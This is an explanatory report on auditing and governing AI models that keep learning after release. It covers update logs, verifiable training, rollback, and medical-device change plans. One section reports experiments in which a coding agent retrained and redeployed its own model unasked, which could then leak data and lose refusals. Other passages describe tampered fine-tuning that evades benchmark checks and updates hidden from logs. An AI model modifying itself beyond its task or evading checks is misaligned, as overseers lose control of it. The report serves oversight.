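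Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If a daily test wrongly reports a change 5 per cent of the time, an unchanged model will set off four or five false alarms on average over 90 days. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 99 per cent. Correcting for repeated testing reduces false alarms but makes real changes slower to detect. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) treats auditing as a statistical problem, in which the auditor estimates the risk that a system is breaking a requirement from noisy and incomplete data.

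They also point out that people may disagree about the requirement itself. The news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants would reoffend, was unfair because its false positive rates differed by race. The tool's developer replied that the scores were equally well calibrated for each group. Continuous monitoring would not have settled the dispute, because each side could have kept citing its own measure. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that safety is even harder to specify, because much research relies on recognising unsafe behaviour when it appears.

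Continuous auditing still requires a definition of material change. Under ETSI's method, stakeholders approve the measurement plan at the start and again only after "significant changes" to the system, its data or its requirements. A coding model could slowly acquire a dangerous skill that the plan doesn't cover and still pass every check. The method is voluntary. ETSI presents it as a way to meet the aims of the EU's AI Act, but the Act does not mandate continuous auditing.

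### What a changed model can inherit

An update rarely invalidates all the earlier evidence. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) treats the case for using a model as a series of links between test results and the claims that people base on them. After an update, the links whose object, conditions or assumptions have changed need to be checked again. For the coding model, an auditor could reuse the malicious prompts, the definition of malware and the scoring rules, but would need new evidence for the 2 per cent result once the weights had changed materially. How much to retest depends on the stakes and on how well the auditor understands the change.

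*When benchmark inferences do not compose* accepts that the proposed use may be impractical when models change too quickly to be retested. Rapid change does not make evidence about an earlier model apply to a later one by default. That seems the right rule for continual learning, although the developer has to pay for the retesting.

Even a small update can invalidate a safety test, so an updated model shouldn't automatically inherit the old result. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites research in which training on a few hundred examples, using a few hundred dollars' worth of computing, removed a model's safety training. Those modifications were deliberate, so they don't show that ordinary user feedback has the same effect.

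*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends testing each accepted update in the configuration that users will get, including its memory and its rules for using tools. It also recommends that these tests be independent of the scores the developer used to select the update. Cursor, for instance, discards candidates that do badly in its own tests, so the remaining candidates' good results partly reflect selection. An auditor would therefore learn more from new tests than from reusing Cursor's.

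The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for makers of general-purpose AI models, has the most precise rule on inheritance. Its safety chapter lets a developer do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For each major risk, the developer must expect no materially different way for harm to arise, and the new model must score no higher than the reference on tests of relevant capabilities, within a negligible margin. The new model must also have no known difference in behaviour or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk materially.

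The reference model must have been through a full risk assessment, unless it was on the market before the Code's publication. If a developer skipped part of a model's assessment because the model counted as "similarly safe", that model therefore should not serve as the reference for its successor. This prevents a developer from making a hundred small updates and comparing each only with the one before it. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the skipped parts of the assessment.

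The rule is weaker on refusals. It requires benchmark scores for capabilities, but for behaviour and safeguards it refers only to known differences. A model that learns from user approval could plausibly drift in how it responds to malicious requests, and a developer who had not retested the coding model on such requests might not know of any difference.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the written assumptions about each component of a vehicle or other machine under version control, alongside the model and its training data. An investigator could then see which assumptions applied to each version of the weights.

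### Duties in law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The law firm ZwillGen explains that the report includes the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses.

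The phrase "substantially modified" sets no numerical threshold, and it is unclear which "existing" model an update should be compared with. The coding model's updates could add up to a substantial modification when compared with the version in the last transparency report, but might never do so if the comparison is always with the previous day's version. Latham & Watkins' *California assumes role as lead US regulator of AI* lists two further duties that may catch slow changes: keeping a published safety framework up to date and submitting rolling summaries of internal assessments of catastrophic risk.

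The EU Code is more specific and requires a company that signs it to submit a Model Report to the Commission's AI Office for each model that could pose large-scale risks. The report explains why those risks are acceptable and, like a live certificate, lists foreseeable conditions under which the explanation would no longer hold. The company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. The European Commission's examples are further post-training, new tools, more computing power per answer and serious incidents.

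If a deliberate change requires an updated report, the company must complete that report and a full risk assessment before it puts the change on the market. For the coding model, nightly learning would have to stop before the weight update that undermined the explanation. A developer might argue that it deliberately chose the learning process but not that particular result. Accepting this argument would exempt the systems that change most often from the requirement.

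The Code also requires companies to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. There are exceptions, for example if the model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed since the last report or a more capable model will replace it within a month. Between full assessments, companies run lighter tests at points they define themselves, such as after a set time or amount of training. They have five business days to give the AI Office an updated report.

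Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are mandatory. When the Code was published, those rules were due to be enforceable from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

### Company policies

Some company commitments concern risk-management procedures more than the model itself. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a template for a hypothetical developer, calls for a review of the company's framework at least once a year or after material changes. A company could complete that review every year without testing the weights it was serving.

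Other commitments do apply to the model. OpenAI requires a review before each stage of a model's release, which is an event trigger. Two earlier policies based their triggers on measured progress. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with gains in efficiency, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for evaluations at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since revised these documents.

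The compute triggers suit new generations of models and would almost never apply to small daily updates. If each night's learning added 0.01 per cent of the original effective compute, a fourfold increase would take about 82 years. The fine-tuning triggers are more useful because they cover all changes since the last assessment, but three months is a long time for a model that changes every night. The imaginary coding model would reach its next evaluation on about day 90, when it would already be fulfilling 11 per cent of malicious requests.

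## Keeping a verifiable record of every weight update

Rules about material change work only if somebody notices the change, and outsiders mostly depend on the developer to tell them. Under another approach, the developer can update the weights freely but must record every update in a tamper-evident log, so that someone can later reconstruct what changed, when and why. If a coding model started writing malware on request, investigators could look for the update that caused it, the data used in that update and the person who approved it.

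Logging adds little delay, so it suits products such as Composer that change several times a day. But it doesn't stop a bad update from reaching users, and it helps investigators only if the entries are accurate and complete.

### What an entry holds

An entry has to identify the model before and after the update, and contain enough detail for someone to repeat the training.

| Item | Contents | Use to an investigator |
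|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hashes of every file the server loads, before and after the update | Identify a saved checkpoint and the version it came from |
| Training data | A commitment, meaning a hash that fixes the data without revealing them | Check that data the developer produces later are the original data |
| Code and settings | Hashes of the training program and reward function; learning rate, random seed, data order and hardware | Rerun the update |
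| Tests | Hash of the test set, scores, and any candidates that failed | See what the developer knew at release |
| Approval | Time, reason, and the digital signature of whoever approved the update | Establish responsibility |

The commitment to the data can reveal the data. If a record shows only whether a user accepted or rejected a suggestion, anyone can hash both possibilities and see which one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each record before hashing it, but must still store the data, which creates a separate privacy problem.

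Part of this format already exists. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) describes a signature format that lists the hash of each file in a bundle, such as weights, configuration files and datasets, and covers the whole list with one signature. Google (2025) announced the first stable version of a model-signing library that can record signatures in a public log. Google notes that the guarantee assumes trustworthy training infrastructure. A signature shows that nobody has altered the model since the developer signed it, but the developer could have trained the model on undeclared data before signing it.

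### Chaining the entries

In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it. If H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data, then

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ).

Suppose a developer makes 1,752 updates in a year, one every five hours, and later wants to hide the data behind update 400. Changing that entry changes its hash and the hashes of all 1,352 entries after it. A computer can recalculate them almost instantly, so the chain offers no protection unless somebody outside the company has a copy of the original final hash to compare with the new one.

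A chain is also inefficient for checking a single entry. An auditor who holds only the final hash would need all 1,352 later entries to confirm that update 400 belongs to the chain. A Merkle tree solves this problem. To build one, software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, called the root, remains.

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* specifies such trees for public logs of website security certificates. In one example, a log has seven entries, d0 to d6. To prove that d3 is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes: one for d2, one covering d0 and d1, and one covering d4 to d6. The auditor hashes d3 and combines the result with each of these in turn. If the final hash equals the published root, d3 is in the log.

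Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to this inclusion proof. A year of 1,752 updates falls between 2¹⁰ and 2¹¹, so a proof needs at most 11 hashes, or 352 bytes with SHA-256. A similar proof, of at most 12 hashes, shows that the current log still contains everything in an earlier version, unaltered and in the same order.

The developer then has to send each root to an outside party, such as a regulator. If it sent them only once a month, it could rewrite about 146 entries before anyone else had a record of them. Sending the root before each new checkpoint goes into service prevents this. Laurie and colleagues also warn that a dishonest log operator can show different people different versions of the log. The regulator, the auditor and the users therefore need to compare the roots they have received.

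### Storing the weights

A hash can identify a checkpoint but can't recreate it, so anyone who wants to test or restore an old version needs the weights. A model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 140 GB, so keeping all 1,752 checkpoints would take about 245 TB a year.

Storing only the differences, or deltas, can take far less space. If each update trains an adapter with 0.4 per cent as many numbers as the full model, each delta takes 0.56 GB and a year of them takes about 1 TB. When training adjusts all the weights, the saving depends on how many stored values change. In the common two-byte format bfloat16, representable values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so adding 0.00001 to a weight stored as 0.02 leaves the stored value unchanged after rounding, and the delta needs no entry for it.

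To rebuild update 1,000 from deltas alone, an engineer would have to apply all 1,000 in order, and one damaged file would corrupt every later version. Also saving a full checkpoint each week adds about 7.3 TB a year and limits any rebuild to about 34 deltas. The deltas must record the exact new weight values, because adding rounded differences could produce weights whose hash doesn't match the log.

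Repeating the training takes more storage than restoring the model. Optimisers, the programs that compute each weight change, often keep running averages of past changes, which must be saved too. With a four-byte copy of each weight and two four-byte averages, the 70-billion-weight model needs 840 GB for each point from which training can resume. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose keeping only a rolling window of recent weights. They calculate that 100 training steps of a model with 405 billion weights would take 81 TB, which is modest compared with the storage large computing clusters already have.

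### What a log leaves open

A published log proves that an entry existed by a certain time and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the entry was true when the developer wrote it. The hashes of the weights also don't show how the model behaves.

Logged test results give some evidence of a model's behaviour, but they can miss deliberate tampering. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) manipulated the fine-tuning of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to change ten chosen answers. All ten manipulations succeeded, but the model's accuracy at predicting the next token changed by only 0.02 percentage points, too little to alert an investigator who read only the benchmark scores.

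A developer can also leave out an update. Suppose the log records one update from checkpoint A to B and another from B to C. The developer could serve an unlogged checkpoint X for one night between B and C, and the log would still look complete. The developer could also train from B to X on undeclared data and from X to C on declared data, then record a single update from B to C. To catch both omissions, an outsider has to check that the declared training produces the logged weights and that the server uses those weights.

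### Rerunning the training

The most direct way to check an update is to repeat it from the logged starting point and compare the results. A correct rerun can still produce slightly different weights, and even one small difference changes the hash. The weights can differ because computers round after each addition and different chips add numbers in different orders. For example, with three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, because each sum rounds back to 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1.00 + 0.008, which rounds to 1.01.

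In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed these differences by fixing the order of every calculation. They trained a model with 1.61 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens and published a hash for every training step. Anyone can rerun a step on an ordinary graphics card, a laptop or a server and get the same bits. Training was about five times slower than with well-optimised standard software, and nearly seven times slower with hashing included.

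Most of that overhead comes from making different kinds of hardware agree. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the overhead of repeatable training at 1.6 to 8.2 per cent when the auditor uses the same hardware as the developer, for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight processors. In an earlier test with the same library as OPEN-1B, *Verde* (2025) found an overhead of about 60 per cent for a model with about a billion parameters on one processor. Under *Verde*'s method, several companies run the same training job, and a referee settles any disagreement by rerunning the small segment where their results diverge. The method needs only one honest company, but it at least doubles the computing required.

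Rerunning a random sample of steps takes less computation than rerunning every step. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a scheme that records every step in a signed chain and reruns about 1 per cent of them. The paper also shows that the record can establish whether particular data were used. The scheme assumes that the developer cannot tamper with the small, deliberately obscured program that signs the record.

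If each step has a 1 per cent chance of being checked, the chance of catching at least one of k bad steps is 1 − 0.99ᵏ. That is 99 per cent for 500 bad steps but 1 per cent for a single one. Sampling is therefore likely to detect tampering throughout a long training run but to miss one bad step in a short update. If an update has only 50 steps, rerunning all of them would be a better check, though it would roughly double the computation.

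Su and colleagues accept small differences between the two runs instead of eliminating them. They compare gradients, the directions in which training pushes the weights, and reject a rerun if the difference exceeds a limit set from honest runs on different hardware. Without checks, an attack that aimed to change chosen answers succeeded 86 per cent of the time on Qwen3-4B. The attack never succeeded when it had to stay within the limit. In the least demanding setting they recommend, auditors rerun 5 per cent of the training, so a provider that tampers with one interval has a 95 per cent chance of escaping a check. A deposit of about $493, which the provider loses if caught, is meant to make cheating unprofitable. That might deter a contractor from cutting corners, but it would probably not deter a large AI company that stood to gain much more.

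Two older methods did worse in the same experiments. Proof-of-learning, from 2021, has the developer save checkpoints so that a verifier can rerun the training between them and measure how far the resulting weights are from the saved ones. It blocked the attack when the verifier checked single steps, but at intervals of 2,000 steps the attack succeeded every time. Proof-of-training-data relies on models briefly memorising recent examples. With this check, the attack succeeded 86 per cent of the time, the same as with no check. Liu and Sharma also found that it can't reliably detect added data.

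When a model learns from its users, a perfect rerun of its updates can show that the logged reactions produce the logged weights, but not that real users had those reactions.

### Proving the training without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the weights or the data. The developer commits to its inputs, then produces a short file that anyone can check quickly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a useful variant called ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to the data and weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. Auditors can later ask new questions about either.

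Producing such a proof is slow, because it must account for every intermediate value in the calculation. *VeriLoRA* (2025) introduced the first system for proving the training of low-rank adapters on large language models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that this system needs two to four minutes per step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At four minutes per step, one processor could prove only 75 steps in the five hours between two Composer checkpoints. Proving an update of 1,000 steps in that time would require 14 processors, and the developer would need to have saved the state before each step so that the processors could work in parallel.

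A proof can also rule out some omissions. The system in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) produces no valid proof if the developer skips a step, changes the order or uses data that the declared policy does not allow. But the proof covers only the training run the developer chose to declare.

Proving a model's test score may be more practical than proving how it was trained. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to a checkpoint and then proves how well it does on text that an auditor chooses. The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on how long the training took. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the main calculations for a 512-token text take 131 seconds to prove, so 2,000 such texts would take about 73 hours on one processor. The method could verify the scores in a log entry, but not the entry's account of the training. Because it scores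 text the auditor supplies rather than text the model writes, a refusal test would have to measure the probability the model assigns to certain replies.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that proofs could cover the largest training runs with an overhead below 10 per cent. A developer would record hashes during training and prove only randomly chosen parts afterwards. Because a developer could invent a consistent record of training that never happened, they want auditors to install devices that independently record the traffic between the developer's computers. They estimate that a deployable prototype is about three years away. Their design covers initial training but, for now, leaves out reinforcement learning, the method Composer uses to learn from its users.

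### Checking what the server runs

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner can't read or alter. The chip hashes the program as it loads and signs the hash with a key that its manufacturer controls. This process, called attestation, lets someone elsewhere check which program is running.

Google already uses such hardware to train models for Gboard, the Android keyboard, on data from users' phones. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each phone encrypts its data before uploading them and attaches a policy listing the programs that may process them. A key service, which also runs on protected hardware, releases the decryption keys only to those programs. Google publishes the policies in a public log, and each phone checks that its policy appears there before uploading anything.

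One Japanese model learned from 17.8 million uploads. An English model trained in three weeks, down from two months for its predecessor, and typing speed in a live trial stayed about the same. Google's system is the strongest evidence that attested training on user data works in a real product, but its models have at most 10 million parameters, 1/7,000 as many as a 70-billion-parameter model. Its public log also lists permitted programs rather than every change to the weights, as an update log would.

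A user's device could check which weights are in use by sending the server a random number. The server's chip would return a signed statement containing that number and the hash of the loaded weights, and an inclusion proof of at most 11 hashes would show that those weights are in the log. The random number stops the server from reusing an old statement. Daly and colleagues list Apple, Google and Meta among the companies that already run language models for users on attested or similar hardware, mainly for privacy. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, proposes signing each output as well. Without such checks, outsiders can only use statistical tests to compare a model's answers over time.

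*AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from a workshop on AI verification, lists several weaknesses of attested hardware. Users have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, the hardware offers limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, and current versions are generally impractical for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory. Attestation also covers only the server that provides it, and the company may run others. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes recording evidence independently of the operator, so that auditors can trace each run of a model to particular hardware and check that the operator deploys only approved models.

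| Method | Largest demonstration | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rerun on different hardware | 1.61 billion parameters (Donaghy and colleagues) | Training about 5 times slower |
| Rerun of 1% of steps | 2.02 billion parameters (Liu and Sharma) | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
| Rerun that tolerates small differences | About 1 billion trained parameters in a 4-billion-parameter model, for honest reruns (Su and colleagues) | 14.3% more computing, measured with 24.9 million trained parameters |
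| Zero-knowledge proof of adapter training | 13 billion parameters, one step at a time (Xia and colleagues) | About 1,000 times as long as the step |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a test score | 13 billion parameters (Liang and colleagues) | 131 seconds for 512 tokens |
| Training in attested hardware | 10 million parameters, in production (Daly and colleagues) | Trust in the chip maker |

None of these demonstrations covers reinforcement learning on all the weights of a model with tens of billions of parameters. For such a model, the most practical check is probably to let an auditor rerun selected updates on the same kind of hardware the developer used. This would require little extra computation, but the public would have to trust the auditor.

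### Covering every path to the weights

A log kept by the training team will miss changes that other people or programs make. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the AI security company Irregular in September 2026, describes experiments in which a coding agent received a routine request to fix an application's wrong answers. The agent and the application ran on the same model. The agent retrained that model and deployed the new version, although nobody had asked it to train or replace anything.

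Agents were more likely to propose retraining when they had access to the weights and to training tools, and less likely to when there was an obvious fix in the application's code. They proposed retraining more reliably than they completed it. Irregular also showed that a model altered this way could later reproduce sensitive information and could lose a learned refusal. These were controlled experiments in which the agent had all the access it needed, so they don't show how often this happens in ordinary companies.

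The control can go in the serving software. If that software refuses to load any weights whose hash is missing from the published log, it blocks unlogged changes whether an engineer, an intruder or an agent made them. The rule also covers compressed copies, adapters and emergency fixes. But it works only if an agent that can train a model cannot sign log entries or change the software that checks them. Irregular similarly recommends controlling whether an agent may modify a model at all and who evaluates and approves the result.

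### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

With a log and saved weights, a developer can undo a bad update by restoring the checkpoint before it. This works well when the harm comes from the weights and the developer notices quickly. The developer can use the hash to confirm that the restored model is the right one. If the developer restores the certified model, the audit's findings apply again, provided the instructions, tools and memory around the model have not changed. For a later checkpoint, the only evidence is the developer's own logged tests.

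Restoring earlier weights can't recall malware the model has already written or private information it has revealed. It also doesn't remove misleading notes the model stored outside its weights. The log can at least show when the bad version was in service, so the developer knows which users to warn.

Rollback gets harder when later updates build on a bad one. Suppose update 900 contains poisoned data and the developer finds out after update 940, about eight days later. Restoring checkpoint 899 undoes that update but also discards the 40 that followed, which may include a fix to the model's refusals.

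The developer might try to subtract only the change that update 900 made. This generally fails, because each later update depended on the weights it started from. Take a model with a single weight w, which each update moves halfway towards a target t:

w′ = w + ½(t − w).

The weight starts at 0. A bad update with target 4 moves it to 2, and a good update with target 1 then moves it to 1.5. Without the bad update, the good one would have moved it from 0 to 0.5. Subtracting the bad update's change of 2 from 1.5 gives −0.5, which is as far below the correct value of 0.5 as 1.5 is above it.

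Repeating the 40 later updates from checkpoint 899 is more reliable. The log identifies the data and settings for each, and the developer can search the data commitments to check whether any of these updates used the poisoned records. However, users during those eight days were reacting to a poisoned model's suggestions, so some of the later data may also be unsuitable. Repeating the updates also produces new weights, which the developer has to test before release.

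Privacy rules can limit how far back a developer may restart training. Google's keyboard system adds random noise to its results to protect users, but someone who saw several noisy results from the same data could learn more about those data. The system therefore does not allow training to restart from before the last released result. In an example from Daly and colleagues, a program that releases a checkpoint every 10 rounds fails during round 206. It may resume from the state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one.

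A developer also has to keep old checkpoints long enough to roll back a harmful update. At one update every five hours, the last 100 checkpoints cover about three weeks and take up 14 TB for the 70-billion-weight model. If the harm takes months to appear, the developer will need older weekly copies or the certified weights. The developer should log the rollback as a new update, since it changes what users get, and keep the bad entries as evidence of what went wrong.

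## Approving changes in advance: the medical device model

An update log helps investigators trace a bad update after it has reached users. Medical device regulators try to stop bad updates before release by approving a plan for future changes together with the product. The manufacturer states which changes it wants to make and which tests each one must pass, and can then release those that pass without applying again. Because the regulator reviews the plan only once, the length of its review doesn't limit how often the product can change.

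The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has developed this approach furthest. It used to approve only "locked" algorithms, which stay the same after approval, so every significant change needed a new application. In 2019, the FDA proposed approving a manufacturer's plan for future changes in advance, and Congress gave this a legal basis in December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains the three parts that such a plan, or PCCP, should contain. The FDA (2025) reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts. The recommendations are not binding, but a manufacturer with an approved plan can get into legal trouble for departing from it.

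### What a plan contains

The first part, the description of modifications, lists the planned changes. The FDA recommends a limited number, each specific enough to test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data to improve accuracy, supporting another make of scanner, and improving results for a subgroup of the patients the device is already used for. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device and whether every hospital will get the same version. If versions will differ, it must describe the local conditions that would justify a change.

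The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data away from the people developing the model. It compares each new version with both the original device and the latest one. If an update fails and the manufacturer can't fix the problem, it records the result and doesn't release the update.

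Baumhardt explains in *Small Change* (2025) that the manufacturer may test a failed update again if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. Retesting is reasonable after a computer fault, but it also gives a bad update another chance to pass. If a test wrongly passes a bad update 5 per cent of the time, two independent attempts give it nearly a 10 per cent chance of passing at least once.

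The third part, the impact assessment, covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect. For example, a manufacturer might add a sensor that gives noisier readings and also retrain its model to react to weaker warning signs. Each change could be safe alone, but together they could cause constant false alarms.

The FDA also wants a public summary of the plan when it approves the device, and updated labelling as changes take effect. The labelling should describe the version people are using and leave out changes the manufacturer has not yet made.

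### Automatic updates

The guidance also covers updates that software makes without human action or review, which the FDA calls "continuous learning". The FDA says only that it will consider plans for such updates. It suggests that manufacturers set "boundaries or guardrails" for the range of automatic updates and advises them to discuss the design with the agency before applying.

In each of the FDA's six worked examples, the manufacturer tests the change, and in five it also retrains the model. A protocol that requires tests before release is better suited to a product that learns in batches, as Cursor's Composer does, than to one that changes with every conversation.

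### A patient monitor and two updates

One of the FDA's examples is a hypothetical intensive care monitor. Its software reads signals such as blood pressure and heart activity and sounds an alarm when a patient is becoming unstable. The approved plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) stays within a set margin of the original device's. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original sensitivity is 90 per cent and the margin is 2 points.

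The manufacturer collects new data and retrains the model as agreed. False alarms fall significantly, and the tests show that sensitivity is still above 88 per cent. The manufacturer updates the labelling, tells users, files its records and releases the new version without a new application.

After another round of retraining, the manufacturer notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins. It wants to advertise this, but the plan includes no method for testing predictions, and the new use could significantly affect safety. The manufacturer therefore has to apply again.

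A change on the approved list can also fall outside the plan if the manufacturer departs from the agreed method. In another of the FDA's examples, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it for a particular group of patients, as planned, but has to use a different standard for judging the right answer. That update needs a new application. Departing from a plan generally makes a device legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can respond with, for example, seizure or an injunction. Changes to the plan itself usually need a new application too.

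### How manufacturers use these plans

Only 43 (5.4 per cent) of 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), according to a study by Patryk Dabek and colleagues in JAMA Health Forum. Eglovitch (2026) reports the findings in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Of those plans, 72 per cent reported all four elements the researchers looked for, and about a quarter reported no arrangements for notifying users. Dabek and colleagues consider the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" and could not identify why so few manufacturers use the plans.

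Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a scarring lung disease from CT scans, shows what a plan can permit. Its developers describe an update in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026). The second version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and reverts to the original model when that information is missing. Under the plan, sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears) could each be at most 10 percentage points lower than the original's.

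The developers tested both versions on the same 300 patients. The new version identified 37 of the 83 people with the disease, up from 34, and correctly cleared 191 of the other 217, up from 188. It easily met the plan's requirement, although the differences are too small to show that it is better. The plan's 10-point margin is generous, since losing that much sensitivity would mean missing about eight more patients, nearly a quarter of those the original found. The new version also had to meet the original's fixed targets of more than 30 per cent sensitivity and more than 80 per cent specificity. If later updates have to meet the same targets, the total decline will be limited.

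The Fibresolve update replaced one frozen model with another, so it provides no evidence about devices that learn continuously.

### Exemptions in Europe and Colorado

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after it goes on the market do not count as substantial if the provider had already determined them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation.

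*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed this description must be. A provider might write only that it will retrain its model every month on new scans, or it might set limits and tests as thorough as those in an FDA plan. The European exemption also often involves less outside scrutiny, because providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems carry out the assessment themselves, while the FDA reviews every PCCP.

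The exemption has no practical effect yet because the Article 43(4) duty it lifts does not yet apply. The law firm Cooley explains that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products.

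Colorado's 2024 AI Act contained a comparable exemption for changes foreseen in a system's initial impact assessment, but it never took effect. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reports that the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the old act was due to start. The new law drops the requirement for impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May, in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), that a legal challenge by xAI could delay it, but Zweifel-Keegan still gave the same date in late November in *A view from DC* (2026).

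### Bio-creep

The main statistical objection to approving changes in advance is that many acceptable updates can add up to an unacceptable decline. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. They often use non-inferiority tests to check that a new treatment is not worse than the current one by more than a set margin. If each accepted treatment becomes the standard for the next, the losses accumulate. With a margin of 1 percentage point, twenty updates that each lose 0.9 points would reduce the share of emergencies a monitor detects from 90 to 72 per cent.

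Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, show that a series of approved updates can make a device worse even if every update has to improve something. In one of their simulations, an update may lower sensitivity and specificity by up to 5 points each. Each proposed update lowers one measure by 2.5 points and raises the other by 1.25, alternating between the two. Every update meets both requirements, but each pair of updates lowers both measures by 1.25 points. Twenty updates would lower each by 12.5 points. When the simulated regulator compared updates only with the latest approved version, both measures consistently declined.

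Bad updates can also pass by luck. If a test wrongly passes 5 per cent of bad updates and a manufacturer submits 50 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92 per cent. If only ten of the 50 updates are bad, the chance is still 40 per cent. This can happen even when manufacturers are honest, because a model can do well on its training data and worse on new patients.

### Choosing what to compare with

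Comparing every update with the original stops small losses from adding up unnoticed, just as it does for a coding model whose malware rate rises gradually. But this comparison offers little protection once a device has improved. In another simulation by Feng and colleagues, the proposed models got better for a while and then alternately worsened and improved. Comparing them only with the original did about as badly as approving every update, because an update much worse than the improved model could still match the original.

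Suppose a monitor starts with 80 per cent sensitivity, improves to 90 and has a margin of 1 point. If the tests measured sensitivity perfectly, the choice of comparison would have these effects:

| Each update must be within 1 point of | Lowest sensitivity later updates could reach |
|---|---|
| The latest version | No limit, in small steps |
| The original | 79%, in a single update |
| The original and the latest version | 79%, in small steps |
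| Every approved version | 89% |

The FDA asks manufacturers to compare each update with the original and latest versions. These comparisons prevent a sudden collapse in performance, but a device could still gradually lose its earlier gains. In its guidance, the agency also asks how manufacturers will evaluate an update against previously validated versions, so it could request the stricter comparison with all of them. Feng and colleagues recommend that comparison, which controlled bio-creep in their simulations without greatly reducing approvals of good updates.

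A manufacturer can seek clearance for a new device by comparing it with one already on the market. If the older device has a plan, US law requires a comparison with the version that existed before any changes under that plan. But once the FDA clears an updated version in a later application, the manufacturer can use that version for the comparison. The agency does not intend to re-examine whether changes made under the plan were adequate when it reviews such an application.

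### A fixed error budget

To limit false passes, Feng and colleagues give the manufacturer a fixed error budget and spread it across the tests. For example, a manufacturer that plans 50 tests and wants at most a 5 per cent chance of any false pass can allow each test a false-pass rate of 0.1 per cent. At this stricter rate, each test would need about 2.5 times as many cases as it would at 5 per cent to have the same 80 per cent chance of approving a good update.

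A budget that has to last forever eventually leaves almost nothing for new tests. Feng and colleagues therefore apply it to a moving window, so the manufacturer regains the budget it used on old tests. In a second version of the method, the manufacturer can also gain more budget by proving that an update is better than the last benchmark. In their simulations, the first version allows an average of at most 0.2 bad approvals in a window of 15 time points. This limit is strict for a device with a few updates a year, but for a product like Composer, with up to 1,752 checkpoints a year, it could let through more than 20 bad updates annually.

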